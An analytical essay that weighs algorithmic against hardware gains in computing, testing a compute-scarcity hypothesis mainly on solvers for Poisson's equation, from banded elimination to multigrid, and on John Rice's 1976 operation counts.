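# Algorithmic versus hardware gains in weather prediction and equation solvers

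## The hypothesis and how scientific computing tests it

Computers now finish calculations that were impractical a few decades ago because engineers built faster machines, and because mathematicians and programmers found methods (algorithms) that reach the same answer in fewer steps. The share of progress due to each varies a great deal from field to field. Some researchers suspect that algorithms account for a large share mainly in fields that had little computing power, an idea called the compute-scarcity hypothesis. The intuition is that a group with a small computer has to find better algorithms, while a group with a large one can wait for the next, larger one.

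Weather prediction and solving certain equations from physics make a good test. Both ran on the largest computers of their day for decades, so if the hypothesis holds, their progress should have come mostly from hardware. Yet researchers in both fields report large gains from algorithms.

### Where the suspicion comes from

The measurements behind the hypothesis come largely from artificial intelligence. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to the published results of about a hundred image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. In the model, accuracy depends on the computing used for training, the number of training images and the year of publication, which stands in for the quality of the algorithms. Depending on which two programs they compared, better algorithms explained 25–70% of the gain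 in accuracy, more computing explained 30–55%, and more training images explained the rest. A summary by Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, rounds this to 45% for computing, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

Algorithms explained 65% of the improvement between AlexNet, the network that set off the modern boom in 2012, and ResNet-50, which followed about three years later, but only 30% between ResNeXt-101, a close successor of ResNet-50, and a much later network. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second (FLOP/s), a speed that the fastest supercomputers reached in 2008, would finish in about eight minutes.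 So algorithms contributed the largest share of the improvement in image recognition when training used very little computing. Later estimates, mostly for language models, suggest faster but less well understood progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, against roughly 2.5-fold in the image study, and credits much of this to better data and to a few methods that help most at large scale.

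Results were similar in other fields. Katja Grace's 2013 survey covered chess, Go, logic solvers, physics simulations and several other areas. According to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. Apart from the physics simulations, most of this work seldom ran on the largest computers of its day.

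The general hypothesis has no particular author, and the closest published version concerns only AI. Erdil and Besiroglu thought their data were consistent with computing budgets having "expanded sufficiently fast to offset the need for such innovations", meaning algorithms that save computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that algorithms contributed only 5–40% of the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023, and that their relative contribution shrank over the period. They thought this was most likely because spending on computing had grown faster than algorithms improved.

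That finding supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown in algorithmic improvement; if anything, the rate rose slightly after 2018. The algorithms' share fell because the other contribution grew faster, which would happen even if scarcity had no effect on ingenuity. The decline may also be unreliable. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Ho has little confidence in it.

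More recent evidence from language models is mixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing, while below the frontier better techniques cut the computing needed to reach one modest test score fiftyfold. This fits the hypothesis. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the most valuable advances, above all the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), gave little or no benefit with small amounts of computing and gains of 10- to 50-fold or more with large amounts. Better statistics can't easily settle the question because, as Ho and colleagues concede, new algorithms and bigger computing budgets arrived together. It is therefore useful to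 look at fields outside AI that have a much longer record.

### Splitting a speed-up

Take a calculation that would once have needed about 32,000 years and now needs one second, a total gain of 10¹². Suppose the new computer performs a million times as many FLOPs per second as the old one, and the new method needs a millionth as many FLOPs. The first factor is the hardware gain and the second is the algorithmic gain. They multiply, so neither can claim a simple fraction of the total, but their logarithms add:

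log(total gain) = log(algorithmic gain) + log(hardware gain)

The algorithmic share is the logarithm of the algorithmic gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Algorithms and hardware each contributed a millionfold gain here, so the share is 6 / (6 + 6), or one half. In doublings, that is about twenty out of forty.

Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran old and new mathematical optimisation solvers on old and new machines, dating from roughly 2001 to 2020. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's account, computers became about 20 times faster over the period. Algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programs, which seek the best plan under simple constraints, and about 50 times faster for the harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Algorithms therefore contributed 42% and 57% of the total speedup respectively, measured on a logarithmic scale.

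Swapping machines and methods in this way is the cleanest design available, but the gain credited to the method can depend on which is upgraded first. For example, a job might take 1,000 hours with the old method on the old machine, 100 with the old method on the new machine, 200 with the new method on the old machine, and 10 with both new. The method's gain is tenfold if the machine is upgraded first but only fivefold if the method is, because the new method happens to suit the new machine. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic share of the total speedup is 50% in the first case and 35% in the second. Erdil and Besiroglu dealt with the same difficulty by averaging over every possible order of substitution, a technique from game theory known as Shapley values.

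The percentages in the AI studies are closely related to the algorithmic share, but they divide up an improvement in accuracy, whereas the algorithmic share divides up a saving in work. The AI studies also compare algorithms with all the computing that developers used, which grew partly because companies bought more chips. The hardware gain covers only the speed of the computers. Ho and colleagues, for example, compare an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold with a roughly millionfold growth in computing used since 2014. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined gain, but the millionfold figure does not measure how much faster chips became.

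Any such figure is meaningful only if the problem, the accuracy and the baseline method stay fixed. Problem size matters because some methods are faster only on large problems. If an old method needs N² operations for a problem with N unknowns and a new one needs 100 × N, the new one needs ten times as many operations at N = 10, the same number at N = 100 and 10,000 times fewer at N = 1,000,000. An advocate can choose which of these ratios to report. A gain that grows with the size of the problem or the amount of computing is called a scale-dependent gain.

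The choice of accuracy target similarly distorts the estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computing requirement for image classifiers halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, but every 0.67 months at 88%. An early method can reach an easy target if given more computing, so much of the gain is attributed to hardware. It may never reach a hard target with any amount of computing, in which case nearly all of the gain is attributed to algorithms.

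The baseline is the easiest part of a comparison to abuse, because comparing a new method with one that competent people had already abandoned inflates the gain. Even fairly chosen baselines can give different results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that when gains in language models depend on scale, progress can look exponential against one reference algorithm and nil against another. They also found that multiplying the separate gains of the changes they tested predicted a 21.7-fold saving over an older design, while combining the changes gave a 7.9-fold saving. Multiplying a long chain of published speed-ups, each measured against the one before, can overstate the total gain in the same way.

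### Equations on a grid

Much of physics is written as differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over space or time to other quantities. For example, the temperature in a metal block has a value at infinitely many points, so a computer tracks it only on a grid, which is a finite set of points. A cube with 100 grid points along each side has a million in total. The differential equation then becomes a million algebraic equations, each relating the value at one point to the values at neighboring points.

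In an elliptic equation, the solution at every point depends on the data everywhere at once. The standard example is Poisson's equation, which gives, among other things, the electric potential that a set of charges produces. Written for a grid with spacing h, it reads

u = (average of the six neighbouring values of u) − h² f / 6

where u is the potential at a point and f describes the charge there. Move a single charge and the potential changes throughout the cube.

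An obvious way to solve it is to guess all the values, then sweep through the grid repeatedly, replacing each value with the right-hand side of the formula. A sweep takes only about seven FLOPs per point, or seven million for the whole cube. But each sweep spreads the influence of a charge only one point further, so it takes about a hundred sweeps to cross the cube and thousands for the values to settle. Elliptic equations therefore left a lot of room for better algorithms. Multigrid, which eventually proved best, does work proportional only to the number of points.

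Elliptic solvers suit the hypothesis test because it is easy to compare a method from 1950 with one from today on the same grid and with the same permitted error. Numerical weather prediction, which computes the physical equations of the atmosphere forward in time in short intervals called time steps, is harder to test. Forecasters have used better computers to make forecasts more accurate and detailed, so there is rarely an old forecast and a new one of equal quality to compare.

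### Two kinds of scarcity

The word "scarce" in the hypothesis can mean either that researchers used little computing in absolute terms or that they wanted more than they had. Weather centres, the public institutions that produce forecasts, fit only the second meaning. They had some of the largest machines of their time, but no computer was enough for long because finer grids need much more computation. Halving the spacing between grid points in all three directions gives eight times as many points, and the time step usually has to halve as well, so doubling the resolution usually takes sixteen times the work.

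DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a recent example of the same split. It trained its V3 model under American restrictions on chip exports, using 2.8 million processor-hours. Josephson notes that a comparable model from Meta took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's total was vast by historical standards but small compared with its rivals'. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "Scarcity fosters innovation". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replied that a shortage also limits experiments, and that if having less computing really led to better ideas, small start-ups would be leading the field. I think RAND's logic works only against the strong claim that scarcity helps overall. A shortage could still shift a group's effort towards algorithms while slowing its progress, and neither commentary measured the share of gains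 that came from algorithms.

The two readings of scarcity imply opposite results for weather centres. If scarcity means having few FLOPs, algorithms should account for a small share of the centres' gains, well under the 40–60% found in optimisation and image recognition. A share of 10 or 20% would then support the hypothesis, while one of 40–60%, sustained over decades on the largest machines and measured at a fixed problem and accuracy, would count against it. If scarcity means wanting more computing than one has, the hypothesis predicts a high share, and a low one would count against it.

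The second reading is harder to refute, because almost every researcher with a computer wants a bigger one. Testing it requires looking at variation within a field. If the reading is right, algorithms should improve faster when new machines are slow to arrive and more slowly when computing is plentiful. The test should use the growth rate of the algorithmic gain, because the algorithmic share changes with hardware even if researchers behave the same way. A high share would not establish this reading, because algorithms whose gains grow with scale would also produce one.

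Clear exceptions from these fields would weaken the hypothesis but not refute it, because it describes only a tendency ("mainly"). The exceptions may also be unrepresentative. Grace described the estimates in the 2013 survey as "optimistic", partly because problems on which people make fast progress attract more notice. Weather models and equation solvers are famous in computing for their fast progress.

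## Solving Poisson's equation on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, 1947 to 1984

The best-known comparison of algorithms with hardware in scientific computing uses Poisson's equation on a cube. It comes from the Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), a report with more than 300 scientific contributors that argued for more American spending on simulation. A chart in the report compares four successive methods for computing the electric potential on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid with Moore's law, here the rule of thumb that computers double in speed every 18 months. The Department concluded that over four decades algorithms alone had made this calculation more than a million times faster, about as much as hardware had. Taken at face value, an algorithmic share of about one half in a field that always had the largest computers counts against the compute-scarcity hypothesis.

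David Keyes, the applied mathematician who edited the report, still uses the comparison. The dates, names and counts below come from Keyes (2024), *Efficient Computation Through Tuned Approximation*. Here n is the number of grid points along one side of the cube. The counts leave out constant factors, and logarithms in the last column are base 2.

| Year | Method | Numbers stored | FLOPs | FLOPs at n = 64 |
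|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded Gaussian elimination (von Neumann and Goldstine) | n⁵ | n⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹² |
| 1950 | Optimal successive over-relaxation (Young) | n³ | n⁴ log n | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 1971–77 | Preconditioned conjugate gradients (Reid, van der Vorst) | n³ | n³·⁵ log n | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| 1984 | Full multigrid (Brandt) | n³ | n³ | 2.6 × 10⁵ |

The operation count falls by a factor of about 17 million from the first row to the last. Keyes compares this to cutting six months of computing to one second.

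### What each method costs

A grid with n = 64 has 262,144 points, each with one unknown and one equation. Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for two or three unknowns, uses the first equation to remove the first unknown from the other equations, then the second equation to remove the second unknown, and so on, then works backwards to find the values. With a full table of coefficients, it takes about 2N³/3 FLOPs for N unknowns, or 1.2 × 10¹⁶ here.

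Nearly all of those coefficients are zero, and the banded version saves work by skipping most of the zeros. If we number the points row by row and layer by layer, the most distant neighbour of any point is in the next layer, n² places further down the list, so elimination only uses coefficients within n² places of the diagonal of the table. Removing one unknown updates an n² by n² block of coefficients. Half of these are redundant by symmetry, and each of the rest takes one multiplication and one addition, which makes n⁴ FLOPs per unknown and n⁷ for all n³ unknowns. The band holds n² numbers per unknown, or n⁵ in total, about a billion at n = 64.

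Repeated sweeps with the averaging formula require storing only a few numbers per point, but they converge slowly. Rüde (2025), in *Efficient Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, demonstrated this on a line of 16 points with a fixed value at one end. After 15 sweeps, the influence of that value had crossed the line, but the solution was still far from correct, and the error remained visible after 511 sweeps. The number of sweeps grows as n², where n is the number of points along each side, so the work on a cube grows at least as n⁵.

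Successive over-relaxation moves each value past the one the formula gives, on the reasoning that later sweeps would move it further that way anyway. David Young worked out the best overshoot in 1950, and with it the number of sweeps grows only in proportion to n. Stonko, Khuvis and Gobbert (2014) compared the methods on a modern computer in *Numerical Methods to Solve 2-D and 3-D Elliptic Partial Differential Equations*. At n = 64, cutting the mismatch in the equations to a millionth took 11,316 sweeps when every new value was computed from the old ones, 5,659 when each new value was used immediately, and 196 with over-relaxation.

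Doing n sweeps over n³ points should take work proportional to n⁴. The extra factor of log n arises because finer grids represent the true solution more accurately, so it makes sense to solve their equations to more digits. Stonko and colleagues found that doubling n cuts the error by a factor of about four, and the number of digits needed grows as log n.

The conjugate gradient method keeps the sweeps but combines all the previous results in the best possible way. On Rüde's line of 16 points it gave the exact answer at the sixteenth step, although the fifteenth was still "completely wrong". In its plain form, the number of steps grows in proportion to n, as it does for over-relaxation, so it is no better in the long run. Stonko and colleagues' tests took 61, 120, 244 and 493 steps for n = 32, 64, 128 and 256. The n³·⁵ in Keyes's table is for a version with a preconditioner, a quick approximate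 solution of the whole system at every step. The number of steps then grows roughly as √n, and the same tests took 19, 27, 38 and 55.

### Why sweeps stall and how multigrid gets round it

The error is the difference between the current values and the exact solution of the grid equations. A plain sweep replaces the error at each point with the average of the errors at its six neighbours. If the error changes sign every couple of points, the neighbours' errors average to nearly zero. If it varies slowly, all six neighbours have nearly the same error as the point itself, so averaging changes almost nothing.

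This can be made exact by writing the error as a sum of waves, with k, l and m half-wavelengths along the three sides of the cube. One sweep multiplies each wave by

c = (cos(kπ/n) + cos(lπ/n) + cos(mπ/n)) / 3

For the longest wave, k = l = m = 1, and at n = 64 this gives c = 0.9988. Each sweep therefore removes about 0.1% of that wave, and reducing it by a factor of a million takes roughly 11,500 sweeps, close to the 11,316 that Stonko and colleagues counted.

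A wave that flips sign at every grid point has c close to −1, so a plain sweep reverses it but barely shrinks it. The usual remedy in three dimensions is to move each value only 6/7 of the way, which changes the factor to 1 − (6/7)(1 − c). Each sweep then shrinks every wave that is at most four grid spacings long in some direction to 5/7 of its size or less, however large the grid is. Three sweeps cut these short waves to about a third of their size or less but leave the longest wave at 99.7% of its size.

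Multigrid exploits the fact that a wave's length, measured in grid spacings, depends on the grid. A wave that spans 16 spacings on the 64-point grid spans only four on a 16-point grid, where sweeps remove it quickly. One multigrid cycle goes as follows:

1. Smoothing: make two or three sweeps on the fine grid, so that the remaining error varies slowly.
2. Residual: compute how far the current values are from satisfying each equation. The error itself satisfies Poisson's equation with this mismatch, the residual, in place of the charge.
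3. Restriction: average the residual onto a grid with twice the spacing, here 32 points to a side.
4. Coarse correction: solve for the error on the coarser grid. Since this is the same kind of problem in a smaller form, use the same cycle again on 16, 8 and 4 points to a side, until the grid is small enough for elimination to finish at once.
5. Interpolation: carry the correction back to the fine grid, fill in the missing points from their neighbours and add the result to the current values.
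6. Smoothing again: make two or three more sweeps to remove the short waves that interpolation introduced.

Each grid has an eighth as many points as the next finer one, so the total work of a cycle is proportional to

n³ × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …) < (8/7) n³

All the coarser grids together add only a seventh to the work done on the finest. A cycle also shrinks the error by about the same factor whatever the grid size. According to James Demmel's textbook, *Applied Numerical Linear Algebra*, no method that only averages neighbouring values can do this.

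Repeating the cycle from an arbitrary first guess would still take on the order of n³ log n operations, because the solution must be computed to more digits on finer grids. Full multigrid removes the logarithm by solving the problem on the coarsest grid first. It then interpolates the solution to the next grid as a first guess, runs a cycle or two, and continues up to the finest grid. The grid's own error falls only about fourfold each time n doubles, so the first guess's error is never much larger than the new grid's, and a fixed number of cycles is enough. The total work is equivalent to a few residual calculations on the finest grid, according to *A low memory, highly concurrent multigrid algorithm* (2012).

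### Three decades from idea to standard method

Multigrid is older than its date in the table. Richard Southwell, a British engineer who solved such equations by hand in the 1930s and 1940s, adjusted groups of points together to remove errors that shrank slowly. The Soviet mathematician R. P. Fedorenko described a correction from a second, coarser grid in the early 1960s, and published a method with many grids in 1964. Nikolai Bakhvalov extended the analysis to more general elliptic equations in 1966. *Algebraic Multigrid Methods* (2016), a review by Xu and Zikatanov, credits the two Soviet mathematicians with the main ideas, but credits Achi Brandt with the first description of a "truly multi-grid method", in 1973. In the 1970s, Brandt and Wolfgang Hackbusch developed multigrid into a method that engineers could use on irregular shapes and nonlinear problems.

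The algorithmic share of the total gain depends on the end date. From 1947 to 1984, hardware improved by about 25 doublings, and the algorithmic share is 49%. If the comparison ends in 1964, when Fedorenko had the essential method, hardware improved by only 11 doublings, and the share rises to 68%. The later date is more reasonable for measuring what users gained, because few people solved anything with multigrid before Brandt's work. By 1984, the best method had been in print for about 20 years. The sources don't establish that scientists ignored it because computing power was growing rapidly, as a supporter of the hypothesis could say, and the language barrier and the lack of convincing test programs are equally plausible reasons.

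### How the gain depends on the size of the grid

At n = 64, the ratio of n⁷ to n³ is 64⁴ = 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. That equals 24 doublings of hardware speed, which take 36 years at 18 months each. The near-perfect match with Moore's law is a coincidence of the grid size. On a grid of 10 points to a side, the ratio is 10,000, equal to 20 years of hardware gains, and algorithms would have appeared to contribute much less than hardware. On a grid of 1,000 points to a side, it is 10¹², equal to 60 years, and they would have appeared to contribute much more. The Department of Energy acknowledges in its caption that algorithms matter more for larger problems.

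The hardware side of the chart is also an assumption, since it shows Moore's law rather than the speeds of particular machines, but it is a fair one. EDSAC, the Cambridge computer of 1949, ran at several hundred instructions per second, and the fastest Cray of 1984 peaked at close to a billion FLOP/s, a little over 20 doublings.

Constant factors matter more. The n⁷ for banded elimination has a constant of about one, as the derivation above shows, but multigrid needs far more than one FLOP per point. If it takes about as much work as seven sweeps at seven FLOPs a point, the constant is around 50. The constant is larger for harder versions of the problem. HPGMG (2016), a project that ranks supercomputers by their multigrid speed, used a rough figure of 1,200 FLOPs per unknown. Its test problem has coefficients that vary from place to place and, according to Berkeley Lab's *High Performance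 Geometric Multigrid*, a more accurate formula for the equations. The next table shows how these constants change the gain over elimination, with the equivalent years of hardware progress in brackets.

| Points per side | No constants | 50 FLOPs per point | 1,200 FLOPs per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 (20 years) | 200 (11 years) | 8 (5 years) |
| 64 | 17 million (36 years) | 340,000 (28 years) | 14,000 (21 years) |
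| 1,000 | 10¹² (60 years) | 2 × 10¹⁰ (51 years) | 8 × 10⁸ (44 years) |

At n = 64, a realistic constant removes between a fifth and two-fifths of the doublings. The constant matters much less on larger grids, because it stays the same while the ratio n⁴ grows.

The gain also depends on the number of dimensions. On a line of N points, elimination takes only 8N − 6 FLOPs (Bueler, 2017), so no later algorithm could improve on it much. On a 64 × 64 grid with n unknowns, Brown University's list of methods gives n² operations for banded elimination and n for multigrid, a gain of about 4,000, compared with 17 million on the cube.

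This dependence on scale may be one reason for groups with large computers to care more about algorithms. Suppose a computer becomes 2²⁴ times faster and all of the new speed goes into a finer grid. With elimination, the 64-point grid grows to about 690 points to a side. With multigrid, it could grow to 16,384. Dongarra and Keyes (2024) point out in *The co-evolution of computational physics and high-performance computing* that better hardware changes the constants in formulas for the work, while better algorithms can change the exponents. They add that a group can use a bigger parallel machine well only if the work grows hardly faster than the memory, which rules out everything in Keyes's table except multigrid. So for elliptic equations, a group with a big machine gains little from a bigger one unless it also has a good algorithm.

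### Was elimination a fair starting point?

Replacing elimination with over-relaxation, the first step in the table, accounts for 15.4 of the 24 doublings, within three years. Preconditioned conjugate gradients add 3 and multigrid adds the remaining 5.6. Such early gains, made when computers were very limited, would fit the compute-scarcity hypothesis if the first step were a real improvement on what people did before.

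Banded elimination mostly wasn't the method people used on large grids. Engineers had used iterative sweeps by hand before there were electronic computers, and nobody could have run banded elimination on this grid in 1947, because it meant storing a billion numbers, far more than any machine could hold. By 1960 engineers routinely solved Poisson-like systems with 20,000 unknowns on a computer that held 32,000 words. Banded elimination would have needed nearly three million words for a system of that size, even on a flat grid. Elimination wasn't an outrageous choice of baseline, and using the full table of coefficients would have raised the claimed gain to 46 billion. But elimination was a method for small problems, and the chart counts its replacement on a large one as an algorithmic gain.

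Over-relaxation is a better baseline. Yousef Saad, in 2018 slides for the mathematics institute ICERM, described it as the state of the art until the early 1980s. Dongarra and Keyes also compare multigrid with a method whose work grows as n⁴ log n, as over-relaxation's does. On that comparison, multigrid's gain is n log n, which is 384 at n = 64.

The chart leaves out Fourier methods, which are a stricter test. On a simple box with uniform coefficients, each wave in the solution depends only on the matching wave in the charge, so a program can split the charge into waves, divide each by a known number, and add the waves back together. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, does the splitting and adding in about n³ log n operations. *An Example of the Importance of Algorithms*, a Virginia Tech class handout with figures that John Rice published in 1983, gives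 7 as the constant for the Fourier method, which makes 7 × log₂ 64 = 42 FLOPs per point at n = 64. (The handout prints n² log n, evidently a misprint, since just writing down the answer takes n³ operations.) Multigrid with a constant of 50 FLOPs per point would be slightly slower on the problem that the chart uses.

The handout also includes alternating-direction iteration, a 1955 method that the chart omits. It solves the equation exactly along every line of points in one direction, then in the next, because elimination on a line takes few operations. Its operation count is 27n³ log² n, which is within a modest factor of the optimum at moderate sizes and less than a third of the count for over-relaxation at n = 64. On a machine that does a billion FLOPs per second, elimination would take 31,700 years for a grid of 1,000 points to a side, over-relaxation 21.9 hours and the alternating-direction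 method 44.6 minutes. The corrected Fourier count gives about 70 seconds.

The algorithmic share therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The table below compares each baseline with multigrid in 1984 at n = 64, ignoring constants and assuming that hardware doubles in speed every 18 months.

| Starting point | Algorithmic gain | Hardware doublings | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banded elimination, 1947 | 17 million | 24.7 | 49% |
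| Over-relaxation, 1950 | 384 | 22.7 | 27% |
| Fourier method, 1965 | 6 | 12.7 | 17% |

With Rice's constants of 8 for over-relaxation and 50 for multigrid, the middle share falls to 21% and the last to zero. On a grid of 1,000 points, the middle share would be 37% without the constants and 32% with them. Over-relaxation is probably the fairest comparison, because Fourier methods fail when the coefficients vary or the shape is irregular, and most practical problems have at least one of these features. By that comparison, algorithms account for roughly a fifth to a third of the progress between 1950 and 1984, less than the 40–60% found in optimisation and image recognition. This result doesn't confirm the simple form of the hypothesis, but it doesn't weaken it much.

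All these figures count FLOPs, and fewer FLOPs don't always mean proportionally less time. In Stonko and colleagues' tests at n = 64, elimination took 8.84 seconds, over-relaxation 1.79, plain conjugate gradients 1.13 and preconditioned conjugate gradients 0.71. Keyes's table implies that preconditioned conjugate gradients should be about 350,000 times faster than banded elimination, but in these tests they were 12 times faster than elimination. Part of the reason is that modern elimination software reorders the unknowns to preserve more zeros. Doubling n to 128 raised its time 58-fold, not the 128-fold that n⁷ implies. The larger part is that elimination makes much better use of the hardware. Dongarra and Keyes note that conjugate gradients typically run at about 1% of a computer's peak speed because they spend most of their time waiting for memory, while the big matrix calculations in the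 standard supercomputer ranking often reach as much as 85%.

The better algorithm's advantage still grows with the grid, reaching a factor of 67 at n = 128, and elimination ran out of memory at n = 256. But the discrepancy weakens the caption's statement that algorithmic and hardware gains "typically can be combined (that is, multiplied together)". Johnson (2013), in *Where Has HPC's Math Gone?*, objected that the two interact, and that programmers have historically gone back to simpler and slower solvers when complicated new hardware arrives.

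### After the minimum

A program that must produce n³ values has to perform at least n³ operations, so no later algorithm can lower the exponent. Only the constant can still improve, and Rüde calls it "the critical quantity" once the work is nearly linear. If multigrid takes 50 FLOPs per point, even an impossible method that needed only one would add just 5.6 doublings. According to Dongarra and Keyes, the fastest computer in the world went from 59.7 billion FLOP/s in 1993 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2024, a gain of 24 doublings. For this problem on a fixed grid, the algorithmic share since 1993 can't have exceeded about 19%, and was probably close to zero. A study that started in 1984 would have found that almost all the gains came from hardware, although computing was as scarce relative to demand as before. The algorithmic share fell because the algorithms had little room left to improve.

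There are two ways around this limit. One is to use fewer points. The standard formula for Poisson's equation has an error proportional to 1/n², so reducing the error a hundredfold takes ten times as many points per side and a thousand times as many in total. A formula with an error proportional to 1/n⁴ takes about three times as many per side and 32 times as many in total. Adaptive grids, which put points only where the solution changes quickly, also reduce the number of points and could add to the gains, according to the Department of Energy's caption. The other way is to require accuracy only in the result that is needed. In an example Keyes gives, an engineer who wants only the heat flowing through one surface to within 1% doesn't need an accurate temperature everywhere.

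Since the 1980s, most solver research has tried to solve harder equations as efficiently as multigrid solves Poisson's equation. Rüde calls the Poisson problem the "fruitfly" of the field, convenient to study but simpler than most applications. An oil reservoir, for example, has layers of rock whose permeability differs by factors of thousands, and an aircraft's shape doesn't fit a regular grid. On such problems, the error left after relaxation may not be smooth on the grid, and the standard multigrid cycle can stall.

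Algebraic multigrid, which Brandt and others began to develop in the 1980s, builds the coarse levels from the coefficients of the equations, so it doesn't need a grid. It groups unknowns that influence each other strongly, so that the coarse problem can represent the errors that the sweeps leave. Xu and Zikatanov describe several later variants that use more information about the physical problem to make the method more reliable. Researchers are still working on how to choose the groups. *On Spectral Clustering in Algebraic Multigrid Methods* (2025) studies spectral clustering, which data scientists use to find groups in networks, as a way to choose them.

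Fluid flow is harder still because its equations are nonlinear, so the coefficients depend on the solution. Brandt handled this with a version of multigrid that transfers the current solution to the coarse grid along with the residual. In tests, it has needed close to the same amount of computation as a linear problem. *A GPU-Accelerated Matrix-Free FAS Multigrid Solver for Navier-Stokes Equations with Memory-Efficient Implementations* (2025) applies it to the standard equations of fluid flow on graphics processors. For the simpler Poisson's equation, *Numerical Study of Geometric Multigrid Methods on CPU–GPU Heterogeneous Computers* (2012) still called the fast Fourier transform the most popular fast solver and used it as the standard for judging multigrid.

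Algorithms can still produce large gains where the best method does far more work than the minimum. Keyes's group works with tables of correlations between weather measurements at different places, in which almost every entry is nonzero. They replaced blocks of the table with compressed approximations that were accurate enough for the purpose, which cut the time for one calculation with 54,000 unknowns from 18.1 seconds to 1.76 on the same computer. For Poisson's equation, a tenfold saving of that kind would use up most of the reduction still possible in the constant factor.

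## John Rice's 1976 count of algorithmic progress

Keyes's chart compares methods on one fixed grid, so it leaves out the gains from formulas that reach the same accuracy with fewer points. John Rice, the Purdue University computer scientist whose later operation counts appear in the Virginia Tech handout, compared methods at a fixed accuracy instead. In *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations* (1976), a working paper for a survey of computing research, he estimated how many multiplications successive methods from 1945 to 1975 needed to get within 0.1% of the right answer.

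Rice considered two problems, each in two and three dimensions. The first was Poisson's equation on a square or cube. The second was a general elliptic equation, with coefficients that vary from place to place, on a region with curved edges. Both had smooth solutions. He assumed an average large computer of 1975, which did 100,000 multiplications per second and nine other operations for each multiplication.

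| Problem | Multiplications, 1945 | Multiplications, 1975 | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 810,000 | 1,024 | 800 | 33% |
| Poisson, three dimensions | 437 million | 8,192 | 53,000 | 44% |
| General, two dimensions | 9.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 million | 360,000 | 48% |
| General, three dimensions | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 3–4 × 10¹⁰ | 12 billion | 63% |

The shares in the last column are again based on hardware doubling in speed every 18 months, or a millionfold gain in 30 years. Rice started from desk calculators and gave no figure for hardware, but the assumption is about right, because a person who needed ten seconds per multiplication would have been a million times slower than the 1975 computer. Rice stressed the last row, where algorithms had contributed more than hardware. These shares would count against the simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis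 if they held up, but the larger ones don't hold up well.

### A better solver and a better formula

In 1945 the fastest method for Poisson's equation in three dimensions was Gauss–Seidel iteration, which sweeps through the grid and uses each new value immediately. Rice estimated that it took 437 million multiplications on a grid with 30 points per side, or 1.2 hours on the 1975 computer. Banded elimination would have taken 22 billion. The tensor-product method, which Lynch, Rice and Thomas published in 1964, takes 1.62 million on the same grid, a 270-fold reduction from Gauss–Seidel. It is roughly the Fourier method without the fast transform, and takes about 2N⁴ multiplications for N points per side.

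The rest of the gain came from the discretisation, the formula that turns the differential equation into equations on a grid. Rice estimated that the standard formula, whose error shrinks as 1/N², needs 30 points per side for 0.1% accuracy. A formula that also uses diagonal neighbours needs only 8, because its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N⁴. The tensor-product method takes 2N⁴ multiplications with either formula, so the count falls by a factor of (30/8)⁴, or about 198, to roughly 8,200, and the time falls from 16 seconds to 0.08. The gains from the solver and the formula multiply to 53,000 and are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale. In two dimensions, the gain was a factor of 15 from the solver and 53 from the formula.

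The formula's gain depends on the solver used with it. By Rice's counts, switching formulas while using over-relaxation in three dimensions reduces the work by a factor of only 53, because the better formula needs 26 multiplications per point in every sweep instead of 7. The solver gain alone gives an algorithmic share of 29% for the cube, close to the 27% for multigrid against over-relaxation in Keyes's data. Holding the accuracy fixed instead of the grid raises the share to 44%.

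### Where the 12 billion comes from

For the general problem, Rice assumed that people in 1945 would have fitted a curved boundary crudely, so the error would shrink only as 1/N, where N is the number of grid points per side. Reaching 0.1% accuracy would take 800 points per side. By 1960 a better treatment of the boundary had cut this to 30. Both versions solve their equations by banded elimination, whose work grows as N⁷, so the smaller grid reduces the work by a factor of (800/30)⁷, or 9.6 billion. Setting up the more complicated equations multiplies the work by four, which lowers the net gain to a factor of 2.4 billion.

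Better formulas between 1960 and 1975 supplied the remaining factor of five. The 1975 method still solved its equations by elimination, so the whole factor of 12 billion came from better discretisation.

The gain also depends heavily on the accuracy target. By the same scaling rules, 1% accuracy would take 80 points per side with the crude boundary and 9 or 10 with the better one, and the gain would fall from 2.4 billion to about 760,000. The gain for image classifiers also depended on the accuracy target.

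### Baselines nobody ran

At 100,000 multiplications per second, the 1945 calculation for the general problem in three dimensions would take about 150 million years. The problem has 512 million unknowns, while in 1976 Rice's group still limited its test problems to ones that fit in 60,000 words of memory. Anyone solving this problem in 1945 would have used a coarser grid and accepted a less accurate answer.

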